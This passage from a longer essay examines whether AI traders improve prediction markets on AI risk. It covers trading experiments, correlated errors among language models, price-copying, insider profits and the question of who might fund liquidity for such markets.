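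An accurate forecaster can still lose money by trading at the wrong moment or betting too much. In the Prediction Arena trial, six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that all six lost between 16 and 31 percent of their stakes on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1 percent. They see the difference between the exchanges as a sign that trading profit is a poor measure of forecasting ability.

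Arora and Malpani replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026, on the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two football games, and let a small language model trade $1,000 on each. The model bought and sold 2,077 contracts and lost 2.8 percent. A program that traded at random lost only 0.1 percent because it made few trades. A simple rule that bought after a price fell and sold after it rose gained 1.7 percent, almost all of it on Bitcoin. Four events and one weak, outdated model can't show much about AI traders in general, but the model's losses illustrate how a frequent trader without an advantage loses money to others.

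Startups report much better results. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said it could not grow its money by the same multiple again, because it had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. Alexander believed him. Human experts can beat the exchanges too, but they may need hours to find a mispriced market and more hours to work out a probability, and they can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can repeat the process in hundreds of markets a week.

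These profits are good evidence that AI traders find mistakes, but weaker evidence that they do so through research, because the most successful bots on Polymarket earned much of their money from timing and order placement. The profits also came from questions where other bettors had left money to be won, which they rarely do on questions about AI risk.

### Three AI traders and a secret

Forecasting tournaments test what one system can work out alone. A market also has to combine facts that different traders hold, which requires traders to infer what others know from how they trade. Galanis tested whether three AI agents could do this in a market that used a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

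The three traders in each market bet on whether a company's profit would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country had passed a threshold, each equally likely to be true or false. Each trader privately learned one fact, or two in the hardest version. All three knew who had learned which facts and how the facts determined the answer. Together they always had enough information to settle the question.

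The agents started with £1,000 each and traded one after another in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Galanis varied the opening price (30, 50 or 70 pence), whether the agents could post public comments, and whether they were told to maximize profit in the current round or across all rounds. Before each decision, the agents received the trading history and a calculation of how various trades would move the price, so arithmetic was unlikely to hold them back. Galanis used eight models, from a small open model that runs on a single computer to Gemini 3 Flash, in eight teams of identical models and four mixed teams. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. In April, Galanis ran another 576 with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

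All the contracts were separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that rational traders will reach the right price at every level of difficulty. The levels differ in how much each trader has to infer.

| Level | Contract pays £1 if | Actual facts | Price after each trader, if all reason correctly | Median price of the right answer, January | Markets ending near the truth: four smartest January teams | Markets ending near the truth: April models |
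|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 75p, £1, £1 | Almost £1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 25p, 50p, 0 | Almost £1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 25p, 50p, £1 | 73p | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 50p, 50p, 0 | 50p | 22% | 17% |

"Near the truth" means the final price was within 10 pence of what the contract turned out to be worth. On the medium level, the third trader knows the answer without looking at the other trades, because a single No rules out a payment. On the hard level, the third trader has to work out from the two earlier trades that both other traders have a Yes.

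On the very hard level, each trader knows the other two traders' facts but not their own. When all three facts are Yes and the contract pays only if exactly two are, the first trader sees two Yeses, can't tell whether the total is two or three, and sets the price at 50 pence. The price would have gone to zero if both of those facts had been No, so everyone can conclude that at least one of them is Yes. The second trader also leaves the price at 50. If the third trader's fact had been No, the second trader could have worked out that their own was Yes and that the contract would pay, so the unchanged price reveals that the third trader's fact is Yes. The third trader, who already knows that the other two facts are Yes, should now push the price to zero.

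Almost none of the AI teams managed this reliably. The task is a version of a well-known puzzle in which children must work out whether their own faces are dirty by watching how others respond. When Galanis asked the models about that puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none recognized it in the market. People struggle too, and in the laboratory studies Galanis cites, most participants reason no more than two steps about what others know.

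Newer models were confidently wrong less often on the very hard markets. Among all January teams, 30 percent of these markets ended within 10 pence of the wrong answer and 38 percent ended near 50 pence. Among the April models, the figures were 10 percent and 66 percent. Galanis calls a final price near 50 pence benign for a trader but unhelpful for someone who wants to learn from the price. Laboratories have released stronger models since April, and some of them may solve the hardest level.

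Real markets sometimes call for the same kind of reasoning. Suppose there is a rumor that a laboratory's model escaped, but the price of a contract on the incident doesn't move for a week, even though several people who would know can trade. An alert trader would treat this as evidence against the rumor, but most of the teams in Galanis's experiment failed to learn from an unchanged price.

### What did not help

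Longer markets were no more accurate than short ones, and neither public comments nor instructions to think strategically made prices more accurate. In theory, none of these changes should matter, because the price should be right without them. But the price was often wrong, so the agents' behavior needs another explanation. Their comments suggest that they couldn't plan ahead.

A trader who will trade again may profit from secrecy, but one on their last turn loses nothing by telling the truth. The agents became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end. But they also became more open in round 6 when everyone knew the market would last nine rounds, and the first and second traders didn't become more open on their last turns. An agent that merely associates certain round numbers with an ending would behave this way. Galanis notes that the tests could have detected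 a moderate effect from comments or longer trading, but might have missed a small one from the strategic instructions.

Galanis then gave the agents a summary of what had worked in the first wave and ran 1,728 more markets, but prices did not improve. The agents' public comments became shorter and less honest relative to their private notes.

Teams of more capable models did better on average, mostly because they less often pushed the price all the way to the wrong answer. Their typical market was no more accurate than that of weaker teams. An agent's profit rose with its own ability and fell with the ability of the others, which affects weaker traders' willingness to stay.

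In theory, the LMSR should have paid each trader £25 on average, but the traders lost an average of £46 each. The first lost £58, the second lost about £100 and the third made about £20. The sponsor, whose money was meant to buy a good forecast, would have made a profit overall, even though some of its markets ended at badly wrong prices. This at least limits how much money a sponsor loses by attracting incompetent AI traders to a market scoring rule, but it would not have protected someone who acted on those prices.

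### Facts that nobody handed out

The experiment shows that AI agents can pool facts when little inference is needed. It doesn't test whether they can find facts themselves, because Galanis gave each trader its information at the start. An agent in a real market has to decide what to look for and which sources to trust, and the fact that would settle the question may not be on the internet.

Prices in markets with human traders also leave out much of what the traders know. Galanis reports that Page and Siemroth (2021) examined 664 laboratory markets from five earlier studies and found that prices reflected almost all of the information all traders shared, but less than half of what individual traders knew privately. The laboratory traders had money at stake and simple assets to trade, so a public market on AI risk, with vague questions and slow payouts, could easily do worse.

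The 212 sources behind the forecast about colds were available to anyone with a search engine. Cheap AI research of this kind may improve the price a great deal on a neglected question where nobody has read the public evidence. It will add less where other traders have already read everything. It won't add what an AI company's staff know about an unpublished test in either case. A sponsor who wants that knowledge still has to offer a large reward, and will pay AI traders from the same subsidy for whatever they can find first.

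Human traders may make a market more accurate even when they have no private information. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran LMSR markets on whether 30 published social science findings would replicate. The automated traders were simpler programs than language models, trained on 402 earlier replications. The human traders came from the relevant fields and had read the papers. Each had $25 to trade per market and had to make at least three trades to collect any winnings. Markets with both kinds of trader were at least as accurate as program-only markets in most of the six fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five studies, so one surprising result could reverse any of these comparisons.

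In a field study that Galanis cites, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) identified informed traders in real LMSR markets from their trades alone. These traders were a small minority, but only they earned what theory predicts for informed traders, and markets that attracted them were more accurate than markets that didn't. If the same holds for AI traders, one that finds a new fact would be worth more to a sponsor than hundreds that have read the same reports.

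## Shared errors, copied prices and the loss of weaker traders

Suppose fifty AI traders join a neglected market on an AI accident. Volume rises, the spread narrows and the price settles at 3 percent. An outsider would probably trust that price more than one set by two people. But if all fifty run on the same model and read the same articles, the price may reflect little more than the opinion of one trader with a larger budget. They may also have taken their forecasts from the old price, so that their trades only seem to confirm it. And if they win steadily, the casual bettors whose losses pay for research may leave.

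### Ten copies of one model

Averaging forecasts works because people make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. If *N* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average is as reliable as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

forecasters with unrelated errors. This is the effective number of forecasters. Ten forecasters with unrelated errors count as ten, and ten with identical errors count as one. If one forecaster's error has variance σ², the average has variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*), and adding people shrinks only the second term. The effective number therefore can't exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand forecasters count as fewer than two.

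Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured ρ for four small language models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They also had ten copies of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trade through an LMSR with a *b* of $100. Each copy started with $100, and each question had two possible answers and three rounds of trading. Copies of the same model had errors correlated at 0.68 on average, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten copies reached 67.6 percent accuracy, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy answering alone. The margins of error overlap, so trading may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that the other nine copies helped. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent whether 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies traded.

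Much of the similarity seems to come from preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people prefer. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model Tulu 3, this step raised the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, so a sponsor looking for one good forecaster would still want the trained model.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the models' errors probably look more alike than they would on forecasts. The copies also followed a crude rule, betting whenever their stated confidence, usually 90 to 100 percent, exceeded the price. Ten copies that traded sensibly would do less damage in a scoring-rule market, because the first would move the price to its own estimate, the other nine would have no reason to trade, and the sponsor would pay for their shared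 opinion only once. On an order book, each copy has its own budget, and anyone who knows the copies are wrong needs enough money to trade against all ten.

### Models from different companies

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 settled Metaculus questions using only the question and its background text. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may have seen some of the results in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the questions most likely to be affected.

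| Correlation between two forecasters' errors | Where it comes from | Ten forecasters count as | Any number count as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Middle of the range Spiro cites for people | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | Different small models, Begin and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | Copies of one small model, Begin and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | Models from three companies, Spiro | 1.3 | 1.3 |

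The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share their mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the result, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who both correctly say 60 percent on every question therefore have identical errors, although neither has made a mistake. Comparing the models with Metaculus's human forecasters gives a rough correction. The humans' combined Brier score on these questions was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the humans did as well as anyone could, about half of the models' squared error came from events that nobody could foresee, and the correlation in the other half is between 0.5 and 0.6. At that correlation, any number of such models would count as no more than two independent forecasters.

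Spiro suspects that the models learned their errors from people. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of Yes on technology questions by 25 points, and the models' average error on that subject was also 25 points. Across five subjects, the forecasters' errors and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance disappeared in later questions, but there were only 60 of those, and chance could easily explain the change. If Spiro is right, a language model's estimate of AI risk may partly repeat what people have already written about it.

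These models are old, but the errors of newer ones don't look much more independent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On questions that settled after the Claude models' training data ended, the models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.62. As before, the models saw only the question, and four of the six came from Anthropic.

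In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models from seven companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Their probabilities had a correlation of 0.943, which alone proves little, since good forecasters should agree that a strong team will probably beat a weak one. But averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047, from around 0.52. Under this score, the average of several forecasts beats the typical forecast by exactly the amount of disagreement among them, so the models disagreed very little, and consulting all seven was little better than consulting one.

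For AI disasters, the worst case is that every forecaster misses the same event. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 companies on 330 hard math problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, compared with about 7 predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also cites a study of more than 350 models in which errors became more alike as the models became more accurate. Math problems aren't forecasts, but the effective number of forecasters is calculated from the same pairwise correlations, so it could also understate how often everyone is wrong together. In summer 2026, AI and human forecasters both gave a 5 percent chance of a Millennium Prize solution that year.

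### Forecasts taken from the price

Many AI traders will look at the price before they forecast, which is sensible up to a point because the price may reflect information they lack. But a trader that sees a price of 20 percent, forecasts 21 percent and buys a few shares adds volume and almost no information. An LMSR pays such a trader next to nothing. Liquidity rewards are easier to collect by copying the price, because a program can read the midpoint and quote around it.

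Copying does more harm when traders treat the price as independent evidence. Suppose a contract stands at 10 percent and a new report doubles the odds of the event. The first AI trader correctly moves the price to 18 percent. The second has read the same report but assumes the price doesn't reflect it yet, and moves the price to 31 percent. The third makes the same assumption and moves it to 47 percent. Their arithmetic is correct, but together they have counted one report three times.

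Journalists can extend the loop by quoting a thin market's price as a forecast, because an AI forecaster that finds the article in a search can mistake it for another source. In the World Cup test, models that could search the web mentioned betting markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models that couldn't. The best model, forecasting two hours before kickoff, scored 0.497 against 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds. It may have read the bookmakers' odds, so the similar scores aren't clear evidence that it can forecast as well as they do on its own.

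Hiding the market price from a model tests how well it forecasts without it, but comparing the model with the market's final price would be unfair, because that price includes news from after the model's training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the Manifold price on the day that model's training data ended. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, studied four AI systems that did receive the price, using up to 200 market questions from ForecastBench. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the price alone scored 81.5 and the best system scored 83.8, a difference that chance could explain. Two of the other systems did slightly worse than the price on the questions they answered.

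A more informative test is to combine a model's forecast with the price. If the model has only copied the price, the combination can't be more accurate than the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, using 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system was less accurate than the price, but the two together were more accurate than the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not.

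*TimeSeek* (2026) also suggests that models and markets make partly different mistakes. The correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. Seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was near 50 percent, but the models did worst against it when the price was near 0 or 100. Contracts on AI disasters usually trade near zero. But in a thin market, a price of 3 cents may reflect only a lack of trading, so the models might do better there than *TimeSeek* implies.

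Traders who follow the price also help manipulators. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which one rich bettor had a biased view. The bettor moved the price further, and for longer, when the others drifted toward the market price instead of relying on their own information. If a company pushed the price of a contract on an AI accident from 4 to 2 percent, every program that quoted around 2 percent would help keep it there.

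People might copy models too. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, comparing the community's forecast before November 2022 with the one after January 2023. The forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models later gave, but they also moved toward the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift toward the models' forecasts was too small to tell from chance (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Detecting it reliably would have taken about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so casual bettors may be more easily influenced.

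### Whether casual bettors leave

AI traders that win consistently would take casual bettors' money faster, and the informal subsidy would shrink if those people then quit.

The exchanges' records show the losses clearly but contain little evidence about who quits. The Kalshi records that Crane and Strumpf used end on election day, so they can't show whether people who lost money came back. Volume is growing, so traders are not leaving en masse, though newcomers may be replacing those who do leave. A better test would use Polymarket's public trading record to compare how long new accounts keep betting in markets with many bots and in markets with few.

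Faster losses needn't reduce the subsidy. Suppose each casual bettor stakes $50 a week, loses 4 cents per dollar and quits after losing $100, which takes 50 weeks. If AI traders double the rate of loss, the bettor quits after 25 weeks but still loses $100. With 100 new bettors a week, total losses stay at $10,000 a week, though half as many people are betting at any time. The subsidy falls only if fewer people join, which could happen if those who lost quickly warn their friends.

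Competition among AI traders could shrink the subsidy even if nobody leaves. Take the fan who will pay up to 38 cents for a share worth 30. A lone well-informed trader might sell at 37 cents and make 7. Ten of them would undercut one another until the price was perhaps 31, and the fan would lose only a cent. The fan is better off and the price is more accurate, which is good for everyone as long as the AI traders already have the information that matters. But competition also leaves less money for research that goes beyond what these traders can read, such as laboratory tests of what a new model can do.

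Slow traders may need protection. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which some participants traded in only 30 percent of the steps. These slow traders lost an average of 3.4 units each when faster agents could act before them, but gained 9.2 when the market collected everyone's orders and filled them together at one price. This benefit disappeared when Claude models supplied the agents' forecasts, because those forecasts were more moderate and the agents no longer got far ahead of the slow traders.

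Traders who do research can leave too. Galanis cites Weller (2018), who found that algorithmic trading can discourage people from gathering information, so that prices contain less of it. If programs can spot a researcher's purchases and buy alongside, they take part of the profit without sharing the cost of the research. Polymarket makes this easy by publishing every trade.

The loss of weaker traders would mainly hurt popular markets. Most markets on AI risk would lose little, since casual bettors contribute only about $550 over the life of an average technology market.

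### Different models, private data and insiders

Mixing different models reduces shared error but does not eliminate it. In the test of small models, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent forecasters.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1,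 because each could replace the other. The researchers work at Mantic, a forecasting company, and the test was too small for the exact figures to be reliable.

A scoring-rule market encourages this kind of variety because copying earns nothing, so a trader needs a better forecast or different facts to make money. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that groups of different models become more accurate by discussing a question, while groups of identical models don't. Giving each agent its own evidence also keeps agents from following one another. For AI risk, an AI trader could produce some of its own evidence by running safety tests on publicly available models, then bet on the results.

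Shared errors also leave human insiders room to profit. *ForesightFlow* (2026) points to cases in which prediction-market prices did not fully reflect what insiders knew. Better AI forecasts remove only part of the insiders' profit. Suppose an employee knows that a company will admit to an accident, and the contract runs on an LMSR with a *b* of $1,000. At a price of 5 percent, the employee can make $2,996. If AI traders have already read the public warning signs and raised the price to 10 percent, the employee can still make $2,303.

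AI traders that make the same mistakes could act as the noise traders the market lacks, and their losses could pay the insider. Suppose 100 of them each trade 100 contracts in a direction unrelated to the truth. If their choices are independent, the orders mostly cancel and leave a typical net imbalance of 1,000 contracts. If their choices have a correlation of 0.68, the imbalance is about 8,300. In Kyle's model, an insider whose information typically shifts the value by 20 cents would then expect to make about $830 instead of $100.

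That profit depends on nobody else predicting the orders. A market maker who runs the same model can predict which way the copies will trade and allow for it. The unpredictable part of the imbalance is then only about 570 contracts, and the insider's expected profit falls to $57. The copies might also assume the insider's purchases are a mistake and keep selling until they run out of money. This is plausible because Galanis's agents were poor at working out what other traders knew. An insider with plenty of money would welcome this, but one with $500 could spend it all without moving the price for long.

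### Paying only for new evidence

A sponsor can also pay for evidence directly, but has to avoid paying for the same fact twice. Chen and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 simulation. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released by a certain day. A sponsor paid a monitor to find evidence, and reviewers decided how each contract settled. Other sites repeated each fact about twice on average. Paying the monitor for every report, instead of only for new evidence, raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, with increases in 34 of the 40 worlds.

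The paper describes this result as "largely by construction". The researchers assumed that a monitor paid per report would pass on repeats, and that reading them would use up the reviewers' effort. The simulation therefore shows how such a scheme could fail, but not how often it would. Paying for new evidence improved the overall score, which combines accurate prices with correct settlement, only from 2.62 to 2.71.

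To test how language models respond to repeated news, the researchers had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read 481 news items in six of the worlds, with and without 992 reworded repeats. The repeats barely affected the forecasts: Sonnet's Brier score rose from 0.139 to 0.145 with the repeats, and Haiku's fell from 0.151 to 0.150. This is some evidence that AI traders will not count one report several times, at least when the repeats are news items rather than prices.

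The payment rule may also affect whether a better model is worth using. When the sponsor paid only for new evidence, people whose agents used Sonnet earned 12.5 units more than those whose agents used Haiku, and they earned more in all six worlds. When the sponsor paid per report, the gap was 2.9 units, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment didn't establish why, and six worlds are too few to settle the question.

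The evidence markets that Hossain and colleagues propose could apply the same principle in a real scoring-rule market. The sponsor can define the quality of evidence so that a near-duplicate of an earlier submission counts for little. Fifty copies of a model that find the same article would then together be paid roughly as much as one copy. People can also submit evidence without betting, which suits a researcher who has a test result but no money to stake.

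The payment is proportional to the market's uncertainty, which is a drawback for rare disasters. By the usual measure, entropy, a price of 2 percent has about a seventh of the uncertainty of a price of 50 percent. A trader with equally good evidence would therefore earn about a seventh as much. To offer the same reward, a sponsor would have to make the market about seven times deeper and accept a correspondingly larger maximum loss.

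## Who could fund markets on AI risk, and when to buy forecasts another way

Suppose a foundation pays $100,000 to make a contract on AI accidents accurate. Regulators, insurers, journalists and other foundations can then read the price for free, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to sponsor the market. Because of this free-rider problem, the market may go unfunded even if the forecast is worth far more to all its readers together than it costs. Whitaker and Mazlish, in Works in Progress, doubt that charging for access would solve the problem, because anyone who pays to see a price can pass it on.

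In the Cato Institute interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson connects this problem to what the exchanges list. Just as newspapers cover what readers will pay to read about, Kalshi and Polymarket list what traders enjoy or want to hedge, because the traders pay. Hanson hopes that people who want answers will become the customers, but he thinks the industry is a long way from that.

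### The farmer who pays for a rain forecast

Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, work out how much such a customer would pay. Their example is a farmer who must decide how much effort to put into planting without knowing how much it will rain. Some local weather experts could find out more, at a cost. If only the experts want to trade, a competitive market maker expects to lose to them and won't open a market. The farmer can open one herself by acting as the market maker, and she may accept the loss because the experts' orders move the price, which helps her decide how much to plant.

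In the model, effort *x* earns the farmer 2*xy* − *x*², where *y* depends on the rain. She does best by setting *x* equal to her best estimate of *y*, and the price then adds

*V*(before) − *V*(after)

to her expected profit, where *V* is the variance of her forecast error before and after she sees the price. Each expert can buy a signal that would remove a share *v* of her uncertainty on its own, at a cost of ½*cv*². Doubling the quality of the signal therefore quadruples its cost.

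The farmer can adjust only the depth of the market. In a deeper market, an expert can buy more before the price catches up, so the expert earns more from a good signal and will pay more to get one. The farmer therefore makes the market deep enough that the price reacts too little to orders, and corrects for this by responding to the price more strongly than its face value suggests.

The table solves the model for a single expert, with *c* at $200,000 and a perfect forecast worth $100,000 to the farmer.

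| | No subsidy | What the farmer chooses | What is best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Farmer's extra profit from better planting | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Farmer's loss to the expert | $0 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the research | $0 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Gain to both, after research costs | $0 | $18,750 | $25,000 |

The expert always wins twice what the research costs. If the farmer bought the amount of research that is best for both of them, she would pay the expert her whole $50,000 and gain nothing, so she buys half that amount. Tetlock and Hahn show that competition among experts helps, but even with an unlimited number of experts, the farmer buys only 79.4 percent of the ideal amount.

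Free riding makes the shortfall much worse. If the same $100,000 were split among ten farms that can all see the price, each would gain $10,000 from a perfect forecast. A farm that sponsored the market alone would pay for research that removes 2.5 percent of the uncertainty, and none of the others would then gain by adding money. Tetlock and Hahn's farmer avoids free riding by keeping her market private, as companies such as Eli Lilly, Google and Microsoft have done with markets for their own staff. But a private price on AI risk informs only the people allowed to see it.

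The model also assumes that the farmer can't affect the rain. A regulator who sees a high price on an AI accident might prevent the accident, and traders who expect that won't bid the price as high. Hanson's remedy is a pair of conditional markets, one for each choice the regulator could make.

In a second version of the model, one trader has a stake in the farmer's decision and trades to influence it, as an AI company might to discourage a new rule. Such a trader can make the price more informative, like the manipulators in Hanson and Oprea's model, and can also reduce the sponsor's losses.

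### Exchanges, foundations and governments

Exchanges have spent the most on liquidity, and they gain customers and fees in return. Polymarket budgeted more than $5 million for liquidity in April 2026 alone, none of it for questions about AI risk. According to *Funding Request for Liquidity Mining Program Extension from Polymarket*, an early program ran on an outside grant of 100,000 UMA tokens, the cryptocurrency whose holders settle Polymarket's disputes. Anyone linked to Polymarket who earned tokens had to return them to the program, and Polymarket treated the liquidity it supplied as a loss leader.

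An exchange that pays for liquidity will favor questions that bring in bettors. If it also has a trading arm, it could also profit from questions on which its customers are badly informed. Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* that several exchanges run other businesses besides a consumer app.

Polymarket also pays for research about prediction markets. *Polymarket launches institute to fund independent academic research on prediction markets* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a first group of 12 doctoral researchers who will each receive $10,000. They may not trade while they take part, must publish their code, and can publish findings that embarrass the company. Polymarket gives the money to their universities as a gift and has no say over results. Similar terms would suit a sponsor of AI-risk markets that wanted outsiders to trust it. But the institute's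 $120,000 pays for studies, so it won't add liquidity to any market.

A foundation has less reason to mind free riders, since it wants as many people as possible to use the forecast. The sums have been small. They include the $6,040 pilot of 2023 and a $20,000 round for forecasting projects of all kinds, described in *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* on Astral Codex Ten. Whitaker and Mazlish write that they are not particularly excited about philanthropic money for generic prediction-market projects.

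A foundation can't easily pay to move a price in its favor, because informed traders would profit by correcting it, but it does choose the questions. A foundation worried about AI might sponsor twenty contracts on disasters and none on whether safeguards work. Readers would then get a one-sided picture of the risks even if every price was accurate.

Governments are the natural answer to the free-rider problem because taxes make everyone contribute. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that this could justify subsidizing some markets, such as the one on the total value of US output that the economist Scott Sumner has proposed as a guide for monetary policy. They are less sure about subsidizing geopolitical markets, since a government may prefer to keep a good forecast to itself.

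Governments have run small trials of prediction markets. Schwarz, in Asterisk, lists the CIA, other US intelligence agencies and British intelligence analysts among those that have tried internal ones. But a 2003 plan for public markets on events in the Middle East, the Policy Analysis Market, collapsed in a political row. Hanson, who worked on it, recalls people objecting that the government already paid prestigious analysts to do this. He thinks institutions are slow to adopt markets partly because the people in charge would be funding a rival to their own judgment.

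Institutions may not use a forecast even when it is free. When Kalshi ran weekly contracts on Covid-19 cases, Schwarz found no hospital system or health agency that used them. A government sponsor could also be biased, since it may not want a public price on whether its own AI regulator will fail.

### Companies with something at stake

AI companies would benefit from knowing which of their safety problems outsiders think likely to go wrong, and some already have experience with prediction markets. Schwarz set up Google's current internal market in 2020. No AI company seems to have subsidized a public contract on its own accidents. A company that did so would have a conflict of interest, because it would prefer a low price and often decides what the public learns about an incident. Its subsidy would also pay employees to leak inside information through their trades. An internal market avoids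 this last problem. Tetlock and Hahn note that some experts are more willing to reveal what they know if they can stay anonymous, which could matter to an engineer whose manager wants to release a model.

Insurers and companies exposed to losses from AI could fund these markets unintentionally by buying overpriced Yes shares as protection. Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that many will. They think companies want protection against changes in prices and interest rates, which existing financial products already offer, and seldom against a single event such as the passage of a law. *Response to “Why prediction markets aren’t popular”* (2024) objects that contracts on the weather and share-price volatility had the same supposed defects and still became successful markets. The newsletter also argues that a successful market needn't take the form of a central exchange for event contracts.

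Market size is a bigger obstacle to hedging AI accidents. A company that wants $10 million if an accident happens, at a price of 2 cents, has to buy 10 million Yes shares for $200,000. Whoever sells them has to lock up $9.8 million until the contract settles. No market on AI accidents is nearly that deep. If hedgers did start trading, nearly all of them would buy Yes, and the price would overstate the risk.

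Media companies get material to publish from prediction markets. *The Wall Street Journal* and Yahoo Finance have partnered with Polymarket to show its odds, according to Grigera Naón. Schwarz considers news coverage the main way forecasts reach the people who could use them, but he has seen no story that began with a prediction market. An outlet or advertiser that paid for AI markets would probably favor the same popular questions as the exchanges.

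Developers of AI forecasters need questions with known answers and good market prices to compare their forecasts with. They currently get both free from existing prediction markets, as ForecastBench does. A developer could still gain by paying for new questions whose answers can't have leaked into a model's training data. It would want thousands of questions that settle within weeks, so a contract on next month's safety report would suit it much better than one on a catastrophe before 2035.

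An organization that wants advice on its own decisions may be the closest match to Tetlock and Hahn's farmer. In *Liquidity Funding for Futarchy Experimentation in Velora Governance*, a committee at the cryptocurrency project Velora and the company Futarchy.fi proposed $50,000 of liquidity for markets on how Velora's decisions would affect the price of its token. Most of that would be a loan, returned to Velora after the trial. They estimated that the loss would likely be $1,500 or less if the token rose by half. The results would not have bound Velora.

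### $55,000 for ten markets

The LessWrong post *Proposal: Liquid Prediction Markets for AI Forecasting*, written before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asked for $55,000 to fund liquidity rewards on ten Polymarket markets about AI, at $30 a day per market for six months. Polymarket then had about 25 AI markets. It was paying $5 a day in liquidity rewards on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad, out of an average of $17,000 a day across the site.

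Paying makers $30 a day in each of ten markets would cost about $55,000 over six months, or $5,500 per market. If informed traders eventually won all $5,500 from the makers, it would pay for one of the $5,000 studies in the earlier examples, or nearly 700 AI forecasts at $8 each. By the earlier break-even calculation, $30 a day would cover makers' losses on only about 60 contracts a day if every customer was informed.

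Makers will post far more than that if they expect few informed customers. If they want 10 percent a year on their money and lose nothing to insiders, $30 a day is enough to keep about $110,000 of offers in place. The post's author, an active Polymarket trader, expected questions about the distant future to suit makers because their probabilities seldom change much in a day. But those probabilities could change sharply if a laboratory announced an accident.

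The author was certain that rewards would raise volume but less certain that they would improve accuracy. The argument for accuracy was that the most profitable traders don't spend time on thin markets, so they might notice an odd price in one but wouldn't research it. The author also disclosed a conflict of interest, since more rewards on Polymarket would benefit its traders, and offered not to trade in the sponsored markets.

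Nobody appears to have funded the proposal. One reply offered to mention it in a newsletter, and another asked why better predictions would make the future go better. The author had been negotiating with a Polymarket employee because outsiders had no formal way to contribute. Polymarket now lets anyone sponsor rewards, so a foundation could fund the same ten markets for the same $55,000 if Polymarket lists the questions.

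### Whether to fund trading or research first

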